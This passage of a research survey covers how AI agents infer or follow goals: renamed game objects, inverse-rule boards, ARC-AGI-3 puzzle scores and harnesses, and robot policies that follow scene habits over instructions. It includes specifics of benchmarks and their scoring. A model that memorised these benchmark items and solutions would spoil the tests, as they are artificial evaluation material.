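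Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS lost at least three quarters of its correct answers however the names were changed. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, placeholders lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points after one move and by 18.1 points after ten. An agent that acts for hundreds of steps might therefore benefit more from familiar names than these short tests suggest.

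Some errors came from models guessing what the designer had meant. In a game called *farmers*, common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows an item should lose any goods of a different type, but the two rules for this were missing. Models calculated the next state as if those rules were there. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked whether the rules contained mistakes, but in the main test it had applied the missing rules without mentioning them.

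The researchers counted these answers as wrong because the task was to apply the rules as written, but the models may have identified what the designer intended. A language prior that can fill gaps in an incomplete specification can also override rules that are already complete. If the model's output does not indicate when either happens, the user cannot tell which occurred.

### Labels for things nobody has named

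A researcher who invents a game still has to name its objects. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) faced this problem in *Lomekwi*, where they built a game to test whether language models would discover a tool without being told to make one. The agent's goal is clearly to open a set of locked doors with a limited number of actions, but it has to work out how.

Examining a door yields the key to a random door and one of several types of shard. Combining the right two types of shard builds a machine that can produce the key to any door. The agent can also keep examining doors until it has all the keys. With n doors, the budget is

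B = ⌊ 1.2 × (n · H_n + n) ⌋

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The expression in brackets is the expected number of actions needed without the machine. For nine doors, this is about 34.5 and the budget is 41, so an agent without the machine can succeed but may run out of actions.

The game gives the doors, keys, shards and machine new random labels in every episode so that models can't guess what the objects are for. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested Claude Opus on 40 episodes with each of three kinds of label: pronounceable nonsense words such as "mifkand", random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", and single letters. Claude solved the most episodes with single letters, 26 out of 40, without hallucinating or making errors in tracking the objects, so the researchers used letters in the rest of their experiments.

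The choice of label can therefore affect the result even when no label has a dictionary meaning. A made-up word may resemble real ones and bring unwanted associations, while a long string is harder to copy and remember. Letters are shorter and less suggestive, so this comparison cannot show which property helped. It does show that a low score with nonsense words may be partly due to the words themselves, not only to the loss of the original names.

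With single letters in place, the researchers divided an agent's success into parts:

S = C · R · E + G

C is the probability that the agent collects the right shards. R, which the researchers call "recognition", is the probability that it then builds the machine, and E is the probability that it opens all the doors once the machine is built. G is the probability of succeeding without the machine. The researchers contrast their game with Minecraft, where GPT-4 had already learned from pretraining that zombies drop rotten flesh, so the task required no recognition.

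Larger models generally opened all the doors more often, but R fell as models grew. Claude Opus built the machine less often than Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Larger models might be worse at noticing what unfamiliar objects can do. Or they might suspect that the shards combine and still decide that examining doors is safer, which in some versions of the game is the better strategy on average. R does not separate identifying a possible tool from choosing to use it, because it records only whether the agent built the machine.

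### Told that the usual winner loses

Board games allow a more direct reversal, because a researcher can change what counts as winning without changing the board. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, did this with tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. In the resulting benchmark, VLM-Fix, a vision-language model is given a finished game and has to identify who won or who lost. The prompt explains the rule without naming the game. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a player who gets three in a row wins under the usual rule and loses under the inverse rule.

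Alam tested 14 models on 300 finished boards per game. On average, the models answered correctly 67.1 percent of the time under the usual rules but only 52.5 percent under the inverse rules. The boards were the same, so trouble with the pictures alone cannot explain the difference.

Several models did worse under the inverse rules than the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing between the two players, which suggests that they were applying the usual rules. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, chose correctly on only 22.2 percent of Reversi boards when the player with fewer pieces won, compared with 65.1 percent under the usual rule. Across the four games, GPT-5.2 was correct 88.0 percent of the time under the usual rules and 76.4 percent under the inverse rules. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under the inverse rules.

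Alam then changed the words for the outcomes. For example, the prompt said that the player with fewer pieces was "KAP" and the other was "POM", and asked which player was KAP. This nearly closed the gap, as the table shows. The gap returned when the prompt also said that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one.

| Wording of the outcome | Usual rules, direct answer | Inverse rules, direct answer | Usual rules, with reasoning | Inverse rules, with reasoning |
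|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 67.1% | 52.5% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Neutral tags | 65.4% | 63.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| Tags with a good and a bad meaning | 66.2% | 53.5% | 85.5% | 77.3% |

The words "winner" and "loser" are therefore only part of the problem. The models also associate having more pieces, or three in a row, with doing well, and they have difficulty ignoring this association. Asking them to reason step by step made them more accurate, but they still scored about 11 points lower than with the ordinary wording. Combining this reasoning with neutral tags removed almost all of the gap.

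The same tags would be a poor remedy for an agent that has to infer its goal, because they work by removing the idea of success, which such an agent has to recognise. Alam's prompts always stated the rule, so the errors are failures to follow a stated goal and do not show that the models had inferred the wrong one. The errors do suggest that a model's expectations about what players want can persist when a designer explicitly says otherwise, much as a useless key drew GPT-OSS-20B away from a goal in its prompt.

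Training also helps if it covers both rules. Alam trained models by imitation of correct answers and by reinforcement learning. Models trained on only one rule got better at that rule in other games but worse at the opposite rule. Training on both rules improved transfer more broadly.

This resembles the problem in CoinRun. If every training example uses the inverse rule, a model can get every answer right by reversing the usual one, without using the stated rule. Including examples of both rules works like moving the coin in CoinRun levels, because always reversing the usual answer is no longer right every time.

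Alam also partly restored accuracy by adjusting activity in a model's later layers, which suggests that some of the error arises late, when the model turns what it has processed into an answer. The result for written boards is consistent with this, because models given text instead of pictures still scored 69.2 percent under the usual rules and only 58.6 percent under the inverse ones.

### The same decisions as three stories

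Names usually come with a story, which can influence how an agent pursues its goal. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, wrote three text games around the same investigation. In one, a student looks for the cause of a disease outbreak on an island. In another, a support engineer diagnoses a computer fault, and in the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a mansion.

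Each game has four stages: the agent must categorise the problem, identify the culprit or fault, trace it, and find a solution or method. The agent can read documents, talk to people, run tests or move between places. It can use each source only once per stage and has a limited number of turns. The prompt gives the agent its role and task, so the study tests how the agent approaches a stated goal.

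Wang and colleagues ran 1,890 sessions with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, giving the agents ten different personalities, such as methodical or preferring to learn through conversation. All three models read most in the computer story, talked most in the disease story and ran the most tests in the detective story. For these three kinds of action, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the personality did.

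The researchers attribute these habits to the pretraining data, in which medical text often involves consultation, technical support involves documentation and crime stories involve forensic tests. This is a plausible example of a semantic cue affecting the choice of method when the goal is already known. However, the games also contained slightly different numbers of people and documents, and a document in one story might have been more useful than its counterpart in another.

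The habits were not always associated with success. Reading more correlated with greater success in the computer story for all three models, with a correlation of about 0.34. But in two of the three models, more talking correlated with less success in the disease story, and more testing with less success in the detective story. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the habits are not sensible adaptations to the games. But these are only correlations, and an agent that is already struggling may talk to more people because it has not found the answer.

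Concrete wording made a personality more consistent across stories. "Prefers learning through conversation" points to one of the four available actions, unlike an interest in "high-level patterns". When the researchers removed such action words from one of the most consistent personalities but kept its psychological meaning, its consistency across stories fell by 95 percent. A designer who wants an agent to work in a particular way may therefore do better to name the actions than to describe a character and let the agent infer the rest from the story.

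## ARC-AGI-3: games with no words, instructions or familiar objects

In most experiments with renamed objects, the prompt still includes the goal. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games launched in March 2026, leaves out both the names and the goal, so an agent has to work out what counts as winning. This brings the benchmark closer than most to a test of identification, although its score also depends on execution. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers built the games and tested them on people.

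On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so fast reactions don't help. Every game has several levels that introduce new rules, and the first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

A language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers. The standard prompt includes the sentences "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model therefore starts with the information that there is a goal, as people did in the disguised platform game, but it has to discover what the goal is.

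### What the designers allow and exclude

The designers limit the games to "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic expectations that people have without instruction. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four kinds:

- Objects hold together, persist and can collide or hide one another.
- Shapes have symmetries, rotations, holes, and an inside and an outside.
- Things fall, keep moving and bounce.
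- Some things act with intentions and pursue goals.

The games never use numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers withhold the games' working titles, which might hint at the goal, and publish only four-character codes such as ft09.

These rules remove semantic cues in the sense used so far, but players can still use some of what they know about games. For example, a player told that a game has levels can expect the first to be simple and the later ones to build on it.

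### Working out the aim of ft09

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) prints the program that its agent wrote while playing the public game ft09, including the rules it found. Eight square tiles surround a small diagram, and each outer cell of the diagram stands for the tile in the same direction. One kind of cell means that the tile should have the colour at the diagram's centre, and another kind means that it should have the other colour. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and the level ends when every tile matches the diagram.

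A newcomer has to find out which squares respond to clicks, realise that the diagram is a plan, and guess that matching it completes the level. A bar along the bottom edge also changes with each click, but it only shows how many actions remain. Later levels use more than two colours, overlapping diagrams that share tiles, and tiles that recolour their neighbours when clicked.

The human baseline was 43 actions for the first level and 12 for the second. Four clicks are enough to finish the first level, so people evidently spent most of their actions there finding out what to do.

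Core knowledge alone probably wouldn't get a player through ft09. Treating a small diagram as a plan of the squares around it is much like using a map legend, which people have to learn to do. The designers excluded letters and pictures of keys, but they kept some conventions of puzzle design, and a pretrained model's training data includes many puzzles.

### Comparing agents with people

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the level score is

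S = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Reasoning and internal calculations don't count as actions. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficiency on some levels can't make up for not finishing others.

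Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among only those who completed the level. The foundation says people can solve 100 percent of the games, which means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48 percent, so a score of 100 percent represents a better player than the typical human.

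### From under 1 percent to nearly 100

The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and uses half of those to test commercial models. The private games are harder than the 25 public ones and have different rules. The table shows how results changed during 2026.

| Date | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | Standard | 7.8% |
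| July | Claude Opus 5 | Private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Keeps reasoning and summarises history | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | Keeps reasoning and summarises history | 99.9% |

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. The score on the public games almost tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

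Memory matters particularly when a model has to infer the goal. If it forms a hypothesis on turn 5 that two shapes should match, it needs to retain that hypothesis on turn 6, along with any it has already ruled out. The low scores from early in the year are therefore poor evidence that those models could not identify the goals.

The foundation used a bare harness to keep human ingenuity out of the score. In one of its tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game but left it at 0 on another. This is a good objection to harnesses tailored to particular games, but it applies less to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games and which OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products.

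ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two kinds of harness. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and with it Astra scored 62.7 percent at maximum reasoning effort. The other preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and with it Astra scored 99.9 percent at high effort and 98.6 percent at maximum effort. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

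The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent come from different tests. With the standard harness, which was also used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a large improvement for models released only months apart. In the better harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none. It should have had little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping a usable history of the game.

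*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with the harness that preserves reasoning. In a separate contest for open-source systems, the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard using an open language model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agent tested ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions, and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. Contest entries can be built specially for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weaker evidence than Astra's of how a general-purpose model handles something new.

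### Testing a goal by reaching it

Twin's agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, has to write its current theory of the game as a program, which shows how it looks for the goal. A high score alone does not show this. One function, T, predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action. Another, R, takes a grid and returns whether the level is won.

Before every real move, the harness checks T against the whole record of the game. For every recorded step from grid s to grid s′ by action a, the program must satisfy

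T(s, a) = s′

If any prediction is wrong, the agent has to repair the program before it can move again. It can't check R after each move in the same way, because it finds out whether a grid is a winning one only when a level ends.

Once T fits the record and the agent has no route to a win, the search for a goal runs as follows:

1. The harness uses T to explore up to 14 moves ahead, looking for states that might be progress. It favours states where a colour vanishes or appears, a small region changes, or much of the screen changes at once.
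2. The agent writes a goal condition that describes what is special about the most promising state.
3. The agent checks the condition against every grid seen so far. None of those grids ended the level, so a condition that accepts any of them must be wrong.
4. A planner finds the shortest route to a state that meets the condition, and the agent follows it one move at a time.

If the agent reaches the predicted state and the level ends, it keeps the goal condition. If it reaches that state and nothing happens, the harness permanently excludes the condition and the agent tries another. If the game departs from the prediction along the way, the agent learns only that T is wrong, and the condition remains possible.

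The procedure tests possible goals one at a time and does not look for a single state that would distinguish between several, although Skoutnev and colleagues describe it as discriminating between rival goals. Even so, one test can rule out a goal in a predictable game, because the goal must be wrong if the agent reaches the proposed winning state without winning. This is much stronger evidence than Gemini's failed searches for the Tea in Pokémon Blue.

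In ft09, the first candidate was a set of tiles that matched the diagram, and it ended the level. But the goal condition described what that one finished board looked like, not the relation between the tiles and the diagram, so it accepted the next level's unsolved board. The agent then rewrote the condition as a general rule. As in CoinRun, only a different level could distinguish the two conditions. Twin's agent corrected the mistake by editing a few lines of code, whereas a pixel-based learner would have needed more training.

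### How often the goals were right

Twin completed 179 of the 183 public levels and scored 93.3 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for the same model in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding harness. Skoutnev and colleagues report that Twin's first idea of the goal was correct on 156 of the completed levels, or 87 percent.

That figure overstates how easy unaided inference was. There are only 25 games, so at most 25 of those levels were the first in their game. On the others, the agent had already won an earlier level and could use it as an example of success. The figure also leaves out the levels that Twin never finished, where the goal may have been hardest to find.

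The program did worse on a stricter count in the same paper. It predicted a win before 646 actions, but only 138 of them ended a level. Its conditions for a win usually included the real goal but were so loose that they also included much else. In one game it predicted 38 wins and was right once, although the agent completed all eight levels. Skoutnev and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of evidence, since 11,557 actions provided information about how the games worked but only 179 completed levels showed what counted as winning.

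Twin's two unfinished games support this explanation. In one, the program predicted about 92 percent of the grids correctly, but the agent used 928 actions on the sixth level without finding out how to win. The other game had a hidden countdown, and testing each idea about the right order of moves used up real actions. Careful experiments work poorly when each one takes many actions and a lucky guess takes few. Twin completed three of that game's six levels, while the ordinary Codex agent completed five by trial and error.

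### Models that saw Breakout

Models can still mistake a new game for a familiar one when it contains no familiar objects. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by two models that scored under 1 percent. Both models repeatedly described new games as existing ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun.

In the game ls20, for example, the player has to find the right combination for a kind of key, but GPT-5.5 treated the game as Breakout, in which a bat bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and scored zero. In another game, movements were mirrored across a line. GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi in turn without settling on a plan. The model took a slight resemblance to a familiar game as an explanation of the whole game, and used up its actions testing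 moves that made sense only in the familiar one.

In these failures, a language prior misled the agent without a misleading name or picture to trigger it. The designers had tried to avoid resemblances to existing games, but a model that can draw on thousands of games can find one in almost any arrangement of blocks. ARC Prize does not report how often this happened or compare the models with people, who may also have treated a game as Breakout for a few moves. Its analysts used coding agents to look for the failures and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special mode that prompted it for more description, so they may not match its thinking in the scored runs.

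Other failures had nothing to do with known games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered within six actions how to turn a container and dip it in paint, but it never worked out that the goal was to use these moves to copy the pattern in the top left corner.

Completing a level does not show that an agent knew the goal, and success can even strengthen a mistaken belief. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus 4.7 decided to click on each target to fill it and never recovered.

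### Separating perception from inference

Some of the early failures may have happened because objects are hard to recognise in a picture given as a row of numbers. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. The text versions kept the logic as close as possible to the originals and still did not reveal the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the private ARC-AGI-3 games in March, completed every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost the same.

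The result suggests that perceiving the grid was a large part of the difficulty, but the two tests differ in other ways. Battleday and colleagues adapted public games, which are easier than the private ones. Some of the original logic was spatial and was lost in the translation. Their harness also preserved the model's reasoning between turns, which OpenAI has shown to make a large difference. The five games show that Gemini could infer unstated rules and goals when both the display and its memory were adequate.

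DiG-bench itself consists of 70 other text games with hidden rules, and these isolate inference better. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them without help. When Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of the rules and the winning condition, but no advice on strategy, it won 69. It could evidently play nearly all of the games, so most of its failures came from not finding out how they worked. The description covered both the rules and the aim, so we can't tell from this experiment which was harder to infer. Some of these games also contain meaningful words, unlike ARC-AGI-3.

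In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied perception by keeping the original games and improving what the model could see. They started with GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness and added one feature at a time.

| Addition | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| None (grids as text) | 13.3% |
| Images instead of text | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when too long | 65.8% |
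| Written notes and advice to keep revising a model of the game | 70.1% |
| Stored images that the model can look at again | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.0% |

None of these additions revealed what any game was about. The model could infer nearly all the goals once it could see the games properly and look back at them, though its earlier score of 13.3 percent might have suggested otherwise. The effect of each feature depends on the order in which Han and colleagues added them. For instance, switching to images helped enormously at the start, but in the finished harness text grids worked about as well as images.

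Twin writes a program to find a game's hidden goal, but an agent can also find it by keeping its theory of the game in ordinary sentences, as VISTA does. Both systems played only the public games, however, and the foundation warns against treating public scores as a measure of general ability. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 percent on those games by replaying human moves.

### Agents that use no language

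Before the full release, the foundation held a contest in the summer of 2025 with three public and three hidden games. The two best entries used no language model to choose their moves:

- StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, came first with 12.58 percent and completed 18 levels. It used reinforcement learning to train a small convolutional network to predict which actions would change the screen.
- Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71 percent. It built a graph in which each screen was a point and each action a link to the next screen, and used this to search for a way to finish the level.

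Neither entry had to identify a game's goal to succeed. Each explored as many different actions and screens as possible and completed a level when it happened to reach a winning state. Skoutnev and colleagues mention a later graph search that needed no training and got far into the games, but used so many actions that its efficiency was close to zero.

We can't rank these agents against the language models of March 2026, which scored under 1 percent, because the two groups played different games. The designers also made blind search harder after the contest. They aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and the squared score gives little credit to a slow search.

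Those precautions make Astra's result more informative. Astra won almost every private game in fewer actions than most people, so it cannot have found the goals by luck. A pretrained model can therefore identify an intended goal without names, instructions or recognisable objects. When such a model does better than a pixel-based learner in an ordinary game, its advantage need not come from knowing what a coin or a key is. Names may still help, as they did in several of the renaming experiments.

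It is less clear what the models use instead. They may have learned from text how puzzles work and how to test a guess, which would be a language prior about activities and goals in general. Battleday and colleagues suggest another source, which is reinforcement learning. Developers now train models this way in a vast range of environments, so a new short game may resemble many that a model has already practised. Such experience might owe little to language.

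The models may also have trained on similar tasks. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours while solving a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, although its prompt had not included the code. The foundation took this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained many such puzzles. Partly for this reason, it made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, but that does not rule out practice on similar games. Separating the effects of language and practice would require an agent trained on just as many games but no text.

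## Robots that guess the task from the scene

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models. To build one, developers further train a vision-language model on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks, until it outputs movements instead of text. They hope the model will use what it had already learned about bowls, stoves and requests to control the arm. The robot receives an instruction in plain words, so it should not have to infer its goal. But a familiar scene also suggests a goal, and several studies from 2026 test whether the robot follows the instruction or the scene.

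π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is one of the most studied of these models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe how it joins a pretrained vision-language model to a smaller network called the action expert. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them into a short series of movements, guided by the camera images and the instruction. The arm carries out some of these movements, and the model then computes a new series. Training is by imitation of the demonstrators.

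### Training without the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a policy on camera images alone, without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same kind of policy trained with instructions.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| LIBERO tasks | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without |
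|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has one task. The Goal group has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy without instructions has to guess, and 9.8 percent is about what it would score by always doing the same task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports this behaviour in another model, OpenVLA-OFT. When the instruction was gibberish or empty, the robot did one default task, such as turning on the stove.

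Lian and colleagues trace the problem to how people collect demonstrations, which is usually by repeating one task many times in a fixed scene. They express the consequence as a limit on what a policy can learn from the instruction ℓ about the action a once it has the image v:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, this uncertainty is zero, and the instruction doesn't help predict the action. "Follow the instruction" and "do what people do in this scene" then fit the demonstrations equally well, just as "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end of the level" do in CoinRun.

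This experiment shows that a policy can work without the instruction, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. Testing for that would require changing the instruction and observing what the robot does.

### A new request in a familiar scene

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots follow the instruction or guess the task from the scene. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps the familiar LIBERO layouts but gives the robot a different instruction that it could carry out. The 50 tasks include reaching for objects that were only background in training, choosing a different object, completing longer tasks with new targets and handling objects absent from the robot's fine-tuning. The researchers recorded whether the robot's gripper touched the named object, and whether the robot completed the requested task or the scene's original task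 instead.

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The models had little or no practice at the new tasks, so some of these failures could be due to poor execution. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the original target from 15 of the scenes and gave the same instructions. Average success rose from 20 to 40 percent. The robots evidently had the skill for some of the tasks they had failed, but the familiar object had distracted them. Part of the gain may also have come from having fewer wrong objects to pick up.

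Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, controlled for skill more tightly. They changed only the name of the object to pick up, keeping the type of movement and the destination the same, and in simulation they used only objects that also appeared in the training data. π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0 percent of simulated trials and for the original one in 86.5 percent. On a real robot, the figures were 10.8 and 80.8 percent. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 did worse on the real robot, at 4.2 and 94.2 percent.

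### Words that trigger a remembered movement

A robot can also respond to the words and still get the task wrong. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee task with two objects, one higher than the other, so a random choice would be right half the time. The test used new combinations of layouts and instructions, but every object and position had appeared in training. An earlier GR00T model, N1.6, chose correctly in 100 percent of trials when the instruction used "top" or "bottom", but in 5 percent when it used "red" or "blue".

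If GR00T had ignored the colour words, it should have been right about half the time. Its score of 5 percent means it was using the words wrongly. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the arm still moved down when the red object was at the top.

The other two models failed differently. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction, while π0.5 often performed close to chance and sometimes stopped moving. The contrast between 100 and 5 percent therefore applies to one model on one task, not to vision-language-action models in general.

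Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models by keeping a scene unchanged, asking for a different object and recording where the gripper first closed. Three models, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location of the scene's original task, an error the researchers call a scene shortcut. π0, a variant called π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in its own training task, although it was now somewhere else. The researchers call this an instruction shortcut.

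The result for π0.5 seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the model usually takes the original object, but the two shortcuts can send the robot to the same place. If the original target is now where the requested object used to be, a robot that picks it up may be following the words to that position. Some trials in which the robot seems to ignore the instruction could therefore be instruction shortcuts.

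Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, examined how π0.5 fails. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, for example, it could smoothly put a bowl there instead, as it had in training. In 381 tests with altered scenes or instructions, 69 percent of runs followed a familiar behaviour, 27 percent met or nearly met the changed request, and 4 percent showed no coherent behaviour.

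When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so it was not just replaying old movements. In all nine tests where they both swapped and shifted the objects, the arm tracked the object in the usual slot instead of the one named in the instruction. π0.5 thus used its cameras to steer accurately, but towards the wrong object. This closely resembles goal misgeneralization, except that the model learned from correct demonstrations instead of a correct reward.

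### Where the instruction is lost

Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity and recovered the requested object almost perfectly, even after fine-tuning. This test is easy to pass, because the classifiers read the activity at the words of the instruction, where the object's name would be expected. The result does rule out that the name disappears altogether.

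Before fine-tuning, π0.5's representations of instructions clustered by requested object, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. The researchers do not claim that this change causes the failures.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by blocking parts of π0.5. The instruction can reach the model's action expert by two routes. The action expert can read image features that have incorporated the object's name and can indicate where the object is now. It can also read the instruction directly. The researchers moved the requested object and ran 200 trials under each condition.

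| Condition | Trials in which the arm reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The route through the image therefore helps the arm find the object, while the direct route sends it back to the remembered place. In the original scenes, with the direct route blocked, the arm still reached its target in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes lead to the same place in these scenes, so ordinary tests cannot reveal the conflict. Blocking either route failed to help π0 reach the moved object, so a closely related model can fail in the same way for a different reason.

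Wulff and Cangelosi measured how much the movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed when the instruction was altered. The movements changed a lot when "left" was replaced with "right" or the instruction was left empty, but comparatively little when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. A robot that understood the request should notice that the object is missing. Wulff and Cangelosi did not check whether the changes in movement were appropriate, so the strong response to replacing "left" with "right" is not evidence of understanding either.

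### What robot training does to earlier knowledge

Training a vision-language model to control robots can destroy much of what it could do before. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested PaliGemma and π0.5, which is built on it, on a standard set of questions about pictures. PaliGemma scored 53.8 percent and π0.5 scored 8.2 percent. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that another model's score on yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains fell from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. Mixing robot training with an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the damage.

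Guessing would score far above 0.04 percent on yes-or-no questions, so that model had probably stopped giving usable answers. A model can do that and still recognise objects, as π0.5 illustrates. Zhang and colleagues found that when they moved an object, PaliGemma's attention from the object's name moved with it. π0.5 kept this ability despite its poor answers, while π0 and π0-FAST had lost it before their fine-tuning on LIBERO began.

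*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the forgetting to the mismatch between internet data and robot data. It describes movements in ordinary words, so that the model needs only small adjustments to learn them. Aissi and colleagues instead repair the model after robot training, by splitting the changes from that training into components and learning how much of each to keep. With this method, π0.5 recovered to 48.7 percent on the picture questions and did about as well as before on LIBERO. But standard LIBERO tasks do not test whether the repaired model would follow an unexpected instruction.

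The behaviour of these robots fits better with later training overriding the language prior than with the prior misleading them. An agent misled by its language prior would do what people usually want in such a scene, but these robots do what the demonstrators happened to do there. The ordinary meanings of "bowl" and "stove" don't favour one default task over the other nine. Similarly, the CoinRun policy with a fixed instruction learned to imitate its expert without looking for the coin. This explanation could be tested directly by training the same network on the same demonstrations without the pretrained weights and checking whether the shortcuts were as strong.

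Changing the demonstrations also changes the behaviour, which supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different layouts. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 400, successes at new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40.

Variety alone was not enough. In one simulated version, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent, apparently because the policy could no longer distinguish scenes that required different movements. A useful demonstration has to rule out the shortcut and also contain visible cues to the correct movement.

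*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) points to another gap in the training data. Instructions usually specify the task but not how to do it, such as where to grasp an object. Language may therefore work mainly as a label for the task. The models tested were poor at following instructions about how to move.

### What counterfactual guidance recovers

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the trained model unchanged. Counterfactual action guidance computes the robot's next movements with the instruction and again without it, then exaggerates the difference:

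a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

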